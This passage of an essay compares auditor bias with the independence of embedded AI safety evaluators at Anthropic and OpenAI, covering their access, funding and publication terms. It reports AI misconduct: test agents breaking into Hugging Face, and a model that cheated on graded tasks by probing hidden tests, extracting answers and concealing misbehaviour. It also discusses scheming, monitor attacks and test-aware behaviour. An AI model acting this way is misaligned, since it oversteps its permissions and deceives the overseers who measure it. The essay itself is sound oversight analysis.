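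The other, which the accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed in 2002, would replace compulsory audits with compulsory insurance against lawsuits over false accounts. The company would buy the insurance, and the insurer would hire the auditor. An insurer that chose a lenient auditor would later have to pay the claims, so it would want to know about the doubtful debt. Investors could also judge from the premium how far the insurer trusted the accounts. This is the more thorough change because it alters whom the auditor works for. An auditor who favoured the insurer would still be biased, but towards severity, because insurers lose money when accounts are too optimistic and seldom when they are too gloomy.

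Nelson (2006), in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, replied that Moore and his co-authors had paid too little attention to the client. Recent reforms had also changed what companies did before the auditor arrived. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for instance, made chief executives and chief financial officers personally liable for inaccurate accounts. Nelson wanted more research on the intended and unintended effects of these changes before Congress or regulators introduced further reforms.

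Threatening managers with prosecution can reduce the harm from auditors' bias without reducing the bias itself. Suppose managers at 100 of 1,000 companies submit false accounts and biased auditors approve 40 of them. If the threat persuades half of those managers to report honestly, equally biased auditors will approve only 20 false accounts. The harm also falls if managers merely become more cautious. If the wholesaler proposes $1.2 million for the debt instead of $2 million, an auditor who is too ready to agree does much less damage.

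Nelson's point is a strong objection to the claim that only ending the conflict can help, but it is limited because managers can be unconsciously biased too. They have an even larger stake in the accounts than auditors do, and a finance director may sincerely believe that the chain will pay. The threat of prosecution will do little to correct him if he sees nothing false in his figures, and the auditor is there partly to catch such mistakes.

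The case for delaying new rules is harder to judge, because they can be expensive. Moore and colleagues report that companies expected to spend about $5.8 billion in 2005 on Sarbanes-Oxley's internal control rules, and the researchers could not say whether the benefits would match the cost. But they also argue that legislators worry more about harm from a new law than about equal harm from keeping the old one. Nobody chose the present system because it had done well in a trial, so it is odd to demand stronger evidence for its alternatives.

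A securities regulator could adapt the Gujarat experiment by assigning auditors at random to some companies for a fixed fee and letting other companies choose their own. Duflo and colleagues advise terms longer than a year in financial auditing, because a new auditor needs time to learn a client's books. The regulator could also ask auditors in both groups to value the same doubtful debts privately, and reward estimates close to what the debtors eventually paid. This would test whether assignment changes auditors' beliefs as well as their reports.

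## The terms on which outside evaluators work inside AI developers

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised to let outsiders examine them from the inside. Both are leading AI developers, meaning companies that build and train frontier models, the most capable of their time. Both have since agreed to take in embedded evaluators to assess their models or safety practices. These evaluators belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and staff.

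The promises followed an accident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's.

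On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised evaluators there "employee-like access". Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to independent outside assessment.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

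OpenAI has supported outside tests of its models before release since GPT-4 in 2023. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, considers such tests insufficient. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training, shortly before its public release.

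By the time outside testers receive a model, the company may have been using it for months. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could do harm during that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. A tester who has only the model cannot check either. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

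Developers worry that deeper access would expose their secrets. Apollo Research replies that an outsider can inspect sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, which would make the developer's claims more credible. It adds that evaluators who work with several developers can build expertise in detecting scheming by AI models, even though no single developer needs that expertise for its products.

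Apollo has an obvious interest in this conclusion, because it had spent the previous months preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But readers don't have to trust Apollo to accept its point about internal use. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, and examining a finished product could not have prevented it.

### Who examines whom

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture bought this year, leads the work. On 15 October Anthropic added METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI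 models.

| Developer and evaluator | Main task | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR, from its own funds | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Unconfirmed | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic: Accenture | Provoking models to misbehave; testing alignment and safeguards | Anthropic | Unconfirmed, but Accenture has fewer rights than METR |
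| OpenAI: Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developer | OpenAI supplies computing; any fee is unconfirmed | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging models during training | Unconfirmed | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run; monitoring | METR, from its own funds | METR, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
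| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI supplies computing and workspace | Transluce, but only on released models and subject to redactions |

Alignment here means that a model does what its developer intends. The "large training run" is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run yet. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

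### What the evaluators can see

The outside evaluator with the widest access is METR, which works inside Anthropic. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic does not let them see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so.

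Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. SecureBio is in the lowest, where an evaluator investigates a narrow question. In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and may publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier so far. When Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, it promised access "comparable to an employee's", as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported, but said the details were still being worked out. A month later, it described all its partnerships except METR's as early, with more limited access.

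OpenAI gives each assessor the access it considers necessary for that assessor's task. Apollo Research's access includes relevant code and data, records of the model's reasoning and rewards during reinforcement learning, and the ability to query checkpoints from the middle of training. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will examine whether training encourages a model to undermine the controls on it, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether the behaviour occurs during internal use, and whether anybody could detect the reasoning behind it.

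OpenAI places considerable limits on Apollo's evaluators. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not because it makes the company look bad. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo may suggest candidates. If any other employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a safety concern might well not want the company to know about it.

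Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees can tell outsiders what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

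METR received much less access from OpenAI than from Anthropic. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have access comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions, including to the developer's code and infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within the chosen training run and the agreed access. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

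*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review selected internal tests, many transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

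Apollo may be the least satisfied with its terms. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo considered them too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a small outlet and no other report confirms the remark, but it fits the title of Apollo's announcement, which described the work as a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations.

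Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, was more severe. He called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had by then fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, so he may hold a grudge, but the terms that Transluce and OpenAI published support his main point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but also concluded that it had not met Altman's commitment.

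### Who pays, and in what form

Of the six organisations, only Accenture is plainly paid by the developer it evaluates. Anthropic chose it, pays it directly and could presumably stop paying. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

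METR does not accept compensation for assessing risks. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Neither Transluce nor its staff take payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and lends devices and desks.

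Apollo, Goodfire and SecureBio are harder to classify. OpenAI says it will give Apollo the tools and computing it needs, but press accounts of the deal do not mention a fee. Nothing confirms whether Goodfire or SecureBio receives one. Goodfire's work most resembles a service to the client. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as calling its own researchers the "primary audience" for what Goodfire finds, and Goodfire will also help debug the models. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

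### The disputes over Accenture and METR

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter in which they asked that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and no payment or reward should depend on what it finds.

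The letter does not forbid a developer to pay for an evaluation, so the fee alone would not disqualify Accenture, but the letter's condition on other business is harder to meet. Accenture makes part of its money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies. It therefore has a commercial reason to want customers to trust Claude, whatever Anthropic pays it for evaluations. Anthropic presented Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage, and it may be one, but an audit firm that sells consulting to its client can make the same argument.

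Anthropic's financial requirements for evaluators are stricter than the letter's. According to Clubic, they bar evaluators from holding shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets the second requirement depends on what counts as dependence. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even if it received Anthropic's entire billion over five years, that would be about 0.3 percent of its revenue. Antle and colleagues would find such a figure reassuring, since a firm with many clients has little reason to ruin its reputation for one of them. But the staff at Faculty who do the evaluations may depend on this contract far more than Accenture does, much as a single audit partner may depend on one client.

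METR's critics object to its connections rather than its income. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Many people at both organisations come from the same movement concerned with AI safety. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That is a good reply to the suspicion that Anthropic has bought METR, but it does not address friendship or a shared outlook. METR has itself disclosed social ties between its staff and developers' staff, which SE Gyges raised in a September 2026 essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

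METR also accepts something of value from the companies it examines. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of use that developers charge for. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, and if it paid full price, developers would earn money from being examined. But METR also uses the tokens for its research and engineering, so they save it money that would otherwise have to come from donations. Free tokens tie METR to the developers less than a fee would, and the open letter would allow them as long as they did not depend on METR's findings.

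### Whether a developer can suppress a bad result

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relayed a report that Anthropic and OpenAI initially wanted significant power over what evaluators could publish because they wanted to protect their trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic published terms that gave METR considerable freedom, and a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had become more open during the negotiations.

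Under those terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. SecureBio, however, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so Anthropic could block an unfavourable review entirely. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report, and Anthropic has said that it will consider giving it more freedom after the present one.

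Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes Apollo describing it, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions. Apollo cannot publish information based on what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to that information or Apollo can establish it independently.

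Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model's monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can publish the fact. If it has only the engineer's word and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they might not know what. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since employees can be mistaken, but it lets OpenAI decide whether to attest to information that might embarrass it.

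Transluce has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. But Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that one of these models deceived the people testing it, it could not report this, as it could for a released model. The restriction covers the stage of development that Apollo considers the most neglected.

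Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected with OpenAI, and can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent but, like a listed company's audit committee, it is still part of the organisation being examined.

Developers can also delay a finding without suppressing it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI set out for assessors in September include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is reasonable if publishing a finding would help criminals get past a safeguard, but less justified if the finding concerns how the company is run.

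### Safeguards, and who can replace the evaluator

Anthropic keeps the embedded METR team apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. The separation protects Anthropic's secrets at least as much as it protects the evaluators' independence. It could help their independence because colleagues who hope for a good relationship with Anthropic have less chance to influence a report they cannot read.

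OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. A cooling-off period is usually a required wait before someone moves between an evaluator and the company it evaluates, so that people don't assess a likely employer. OpenAI also reviews and approves Transluce's embedded staff, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable for people who will see trade secrets, but it also lets the developer judge whether its own examiners have a conflict.

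The most useful protection may be an evaluator's right to describe what it was not allowed to examine. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have some form of this right. Transluce will record its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can compare them with those of other evaluations that use the standard. Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors investigate, or let it set different terms for each of them. Publishing the limits lets readers see how far this objection applies, but does not answer it.

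Anthropic and OpenAI each selected their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this was itself a reason to doubt the reviews' independence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

The developers also have considerable power over whether the work continues. Transluce's published terms include no rule for ending its pilot early, but the pilot lasts only six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. OpenAI can therefore end the work without dismissing Transluce, by not agreeing to the next stage.

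Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, which know their own risks better than any outsider, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them. According to Tom's Hardware, some critics think the arrangement more closely resembles the conflicts of interest of private accountants, and conclude that only government regulation would be enough.

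## Where bias could enter an AI safety evaluation

METR and Transluce take no fee from the developers they examine, which removes one of an auditor's main reasons to please a client. Bias may remain, since people in the accident experiments slanted their judgments even though they earned nothing by it. Evaluators also have fewer settled rules to follow than auditors do, so they have more room for interpretation.

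Evaluators decide which questions to ask, how hard to push the model, how to score odd results, whether the results cross a threshold, and how to word the conclusion. The published evaluations show how much freedom evaluators have at each step, but none proves that an evaluator was biased. I infer the possible biases from research on other professionals.

### Choosing the questions

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models. In February 2026 it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main reason was that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of AI researchers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that full automation was too narrow a test, because progress could speed up enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments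 while people only set the direction.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to AI. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that staff told METR that the AI mainly assisted researchers and seldom worked alone. The finding concerns later models, so it doesn't prove the February rating wrong, but anyone who had asked only about full automation would have missed the speedup.

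An evaluator who favoured the developer would tend to drop questions with embarrassing answers, and could usually give a respectable reason for doing so. Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the core threats in its August 2026 report because it did not consider them catastrophic enough on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understood the argument but found the omission odd. An evaluator who feared AI might instead focus on spectacular failures and neglect dull, likely ones.

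The wording of a question can also favour one answer. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI phrases Apollo's four questions as claims to assess, such as the claim that training did not encourage subversion. Each claim is the answer OpenAI hopes for. Apollo may test the claims severely, but someone who asks whether a welcome claim has enough support often accepts less evidence than someone who asks whether it could be false.

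This kind of slant would show up in a dated list of the questions the evaluators considered, who proposed each one, and why they rejected any of them. Apollo plans to publish the questions it could not assess, which would provide part of such a list but leave out questions that nobody raised.

### Deciding how hard to push the model

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester gave it poor instructions. Evaluators therefore try to bring out its best performance with better prompts, extra tools or further training, a process they call elicitation. METR (2024) gave three reasons for doing this: someone might modify a stolen or published model, many users will experiment with clever prompts, and a developer might have adjusted the model so that it fails the particular tasks in the test.

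The hard part of an evaluation is knowing when to stop looking for problems. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported that the pair found several new vulnerabilities. A successful attack needs little interpretation, but if they had found nothing, readers would have needed to know how hard they tried.

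Suppose each attempt to get around a safeguard has an independent 5 percent chance of success. An evaluator who stops after ten attempts will find no weakness 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). One who makes fifty attempts will find none only 8 percent of the time. Neither has misreported anything, but an evaluator who hopes the safeguard works may feel satisfied after ten failed attempts, while one who expects it to fail keeps trying.

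Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Mint in *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, developers can easily use "motivated reasoning" to cut safety work a little short and stay competitive. His firm offers outside testing as an alternative, so he has an interest in saying this, but outside evaluators face the same temptation when their time on site runs out.

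Evaluators can make an early stop visible by fixing the number of attempts or hours beforehand and publishing a log of what they tried. Readers can also use the log to tell when a result has gone out of date. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) advises retesting when a developer adds tools to a model, or when outside research gives users new ways to draw out its abilities.

### Scoring runs in which the model cheated

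In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). METR summarises such tests with a time horizon. It records how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a longer horizon can do more work on its own, which makes it more useful and potentially more dangerous.

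GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated.

In a hypothetical set of ten runs on tasks of the same length, a model solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 50% if it excludes them and 70% if it counts them as successes. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so METR's choice determines whether the estimated horizon is shorter than these tasks, equal to them or longer.

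| Treatment of runs with cheating | Success rate in the invented runs | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 3 of 6 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 | over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each treatment has some merit. METR normally counts cheating as failure, because the model did not do the assigned task. But a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly, so this can underestimate its ability. Counting the runs as successes gives credit for the skill needed to find an exploit, and a dangerous model is unlikely to follow the rules of a test. But it doesn't show that the model could have written the software. Discarding the runs avoids both errors but left METR with no data on several of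 the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and an evaluator could report either without misrecording a run. In the doubtful debt example, I supposed that an auditor could defend any figure from $500,000 to $2 million, a factor of four. The auditor would also have accounting standards to apply, and the retail chain would eventually pay or fail to pay. No later event will reveal how long GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was in June 2026. Some accounting entries, such as the value of a business with no comparable sales, leave nearly as much room for judgment, but most leave much less.

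The way a wish to please the developer would push the figure is also less clear than in a financial audit. A company usually wants its auditor to accept a higher profit, but an AI developer may want a long time horizon to impress customers and a short one to avoid expensive safeguards. An evaluator's bias would depend partly on which of these he thought the developer cared about more.

Publishing all three figures limited the damage any such bias could do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours on its own would have put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. A figure of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, would have suggested a huge leap. Readers who saw both could tell that the counting rule affected the result more than anything else METR had measured.

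All three figures still depend on which runs METR recognised as cheating. A reviewer who missed some would raise the first two estimates, because missed cheating counts as honest success, and leave the third unchanged. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) says that METR found in an earlier report that at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. To reveal any bias in this labelling, METR could have two people label each run without knowing whose model produced it, and publish their reasons and how often they disagreed.

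METR also had to reach a conclusion without a usable horizon. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, citing the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This may well be right, but publishing three figures for the horizon can't prevent bias in choosing the evidence used instead, some of which came from the developer.

### Comparing the evidence with a threshold

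Developers define capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concluded that the model did not even reach "High", the threshold below it. The two conclusions are compatible, but METR's supports only the claim that the model did not reach "Critical". A reader who heard that outsiders had checked the model might easily think they had also ruled out "High".

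METR, the assessor, openly disagreed with Anthropic about the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 report. Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of the tests Anthropic used to measure autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45 percent had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1 percent. METR called this a significant problem and recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent.

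Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

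This is close to what Kunda described, except that it happened within a company rather than in one person's mind. Anthropic questioned the five employees whose answers implied more risk, but not the other eleven. If some people in each group had misread the question, the follow-up could correct only the mistakes that made the model look dangerous. METR had only summaries of the conversations, but saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, and it classed the follow-up as a minor issue.

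METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. METR (2026) said that it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's evidence were all it had. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field since its release. An auditor who wanted to keep a client might also reject the client's reasons and then find better ones for the same conclusion. METR guarded against that suspicion by naming the evidence that had persuaded it. An auditor would not have months of public experience to rely on for a model that the developer uses only internally.

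Bias could also enter through verbal ratings. In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", while accepting that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". If honest people can defend either rating, a small bias is enough to determine which one they choose. Developers and evaluators could leave less room for bias by writing down, before any testing, which results would justify each rating.

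A difference between an assessor's estimate and a developer's need not come from bias. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's published figure was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the gap to METR's inclusion of newer, unreleased models. The figures hardly conflict, since 1.7 lies inside METR's interval.

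The threshold was more contentious than the measurement, because people who agree on a factor of 1.9 can still disagree about whether it is the "dramatic acceleration" of AI research that Anthropic's safety policy refers to. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was reading her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed that line. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but left the company's position on its policy to a later report, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

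### Wording the conclusion

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and called this reassuring. It reasoned that since OpenAI had noticed and shared these faults, OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a model that was seeking power. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

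I think it is defensible to treat visible misbehaviour as reassuring and its absence as possibly alarming, but this leaves an evaluator free to take a reassuring or an alarmed tone about almost any result. METR reduced that freedom a little by announcing in advance how it might interpret a cleaner record. It could go further by saying which findings would show that OpenAI's monitoring had failed.

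OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the June summary. METR said it did not change its conclusions or tone in response. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. Even with no changes after review, a writer who knows that the developer's lawyers will read every sentence may choose milder words in the first draft without noticing.

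Comparing drafts can reveal some of this. METR published its reviews of both the original and the expected revised version of the February report, with an appendix on the differences. It dropped the complaint about the miscounted survey answer from the later review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR (2026) did the same with its review of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. Readers of these reviews can see what the developer changed and which criticisms METR then withdrew, whereas investors who read a company's audit report see only the final opinion.

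The November report is much harder to check. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR also disclosed disagreement within its own team, which is useful to know when the evidence is missing. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full text. If someone whom neither organisation controls held a copy, a later reader could at least compare the wording with the evidence.

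### Shared offices and the bank examiner

METR's embedded team at Anthropic sits among the people whose work it judges. Work on the November report began before the embedded programme and was separate from it, but that team also worked closely with Anthropic. Two of the company's researchers met METR frequently, collected data, carried out analyses and commented on the work. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. But an evaluator who first sees the data through an insider's analysis may find it hard to think of a different analysis, much as the E-Settle agents may have struggled to forget their clients' figures.

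If evaluators come to identify with a developer as quickly as Bauer suggests auditors do with a client, replacing them every few years would do little to reduce bias. Evaluators could also become lenient if staff move between them and developers, since people may judge former colleagues, or a company they hope to join, more kindly.

Even an impartial evaluator at a distance from the company will hear too favourable an account if worried employees keep quiet and contented ones talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three safety employees whom OpenAI fired in the autumn, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid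 to speak.

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners helps to separate the effect of closeness from that of the power to hire and dismiss. Examiners who work in a bank's offices also have lunch with the people they supervise, but they answer to a regulator. If they grew lenient, it could not be because they feared the bank would replace them. Like them, METR's team does not depend on a fee, but it needs the developer's consent to come back. The use of on-site examiners suggests at most that regulators consider the access worth the risk, not that closeness is harmless.

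Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison with bank examiners is unfavorable to Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff, whereas six people at Anthropic will spend most of their capacity just keeping up. This is a vendor's opinion, and he offered no data. But his point about rotation is sensible, since returning evaluators may look mainly where they found problems last time, as Short and colleagues suggested of factory auditors. METR could replace one or two of its six people every few months, which would bring in new perspectives without losing what the others had learned.

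### Harm that may never come

An evaluator who reports a serious problem may face an unpleasant meeting that week and less access the following year. The harm from a lenient report is uncertain and may be years away. Auditors are in a similar position, except that they can expect a lawsuit if a company collapses. An evaluator who wrongly reassured the public would mainly lose his reputation, and only if someone could trace the harm to the risk he missed.

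The auditor may also never find out that he was wrong. Suppose he estimates that each of ten models has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, when the true chance is one in fifty. The probability that none of the ten causes one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. If none did, he would probably conclude that his judgment had been good.

The argument about strangers is weaker here than in auditing, because the victims of an AI catastrophe could include the evaluator, his family and his friends at the developer. An evaluator who takes that possibility seriously has a personal reason to be severe, even if he gives little weight to strangers.

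### Motives that favour severity

Many evaluators entered this work because they fear what AI might do, and some of their donors presumably share the fear. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months for work that included investigating AI incidents and tracking whether AI systems were improving themselves. An alarming finding could make such work look more urgent and help with future fundraising. The idea that this might bias evaluators toward alarm is an inference, but anyone who suspects, on psychological grounds, that desks at AI companies and friendships with their staff make evaluators lenient should be ready to accept it, because that suspicion is an inference too.

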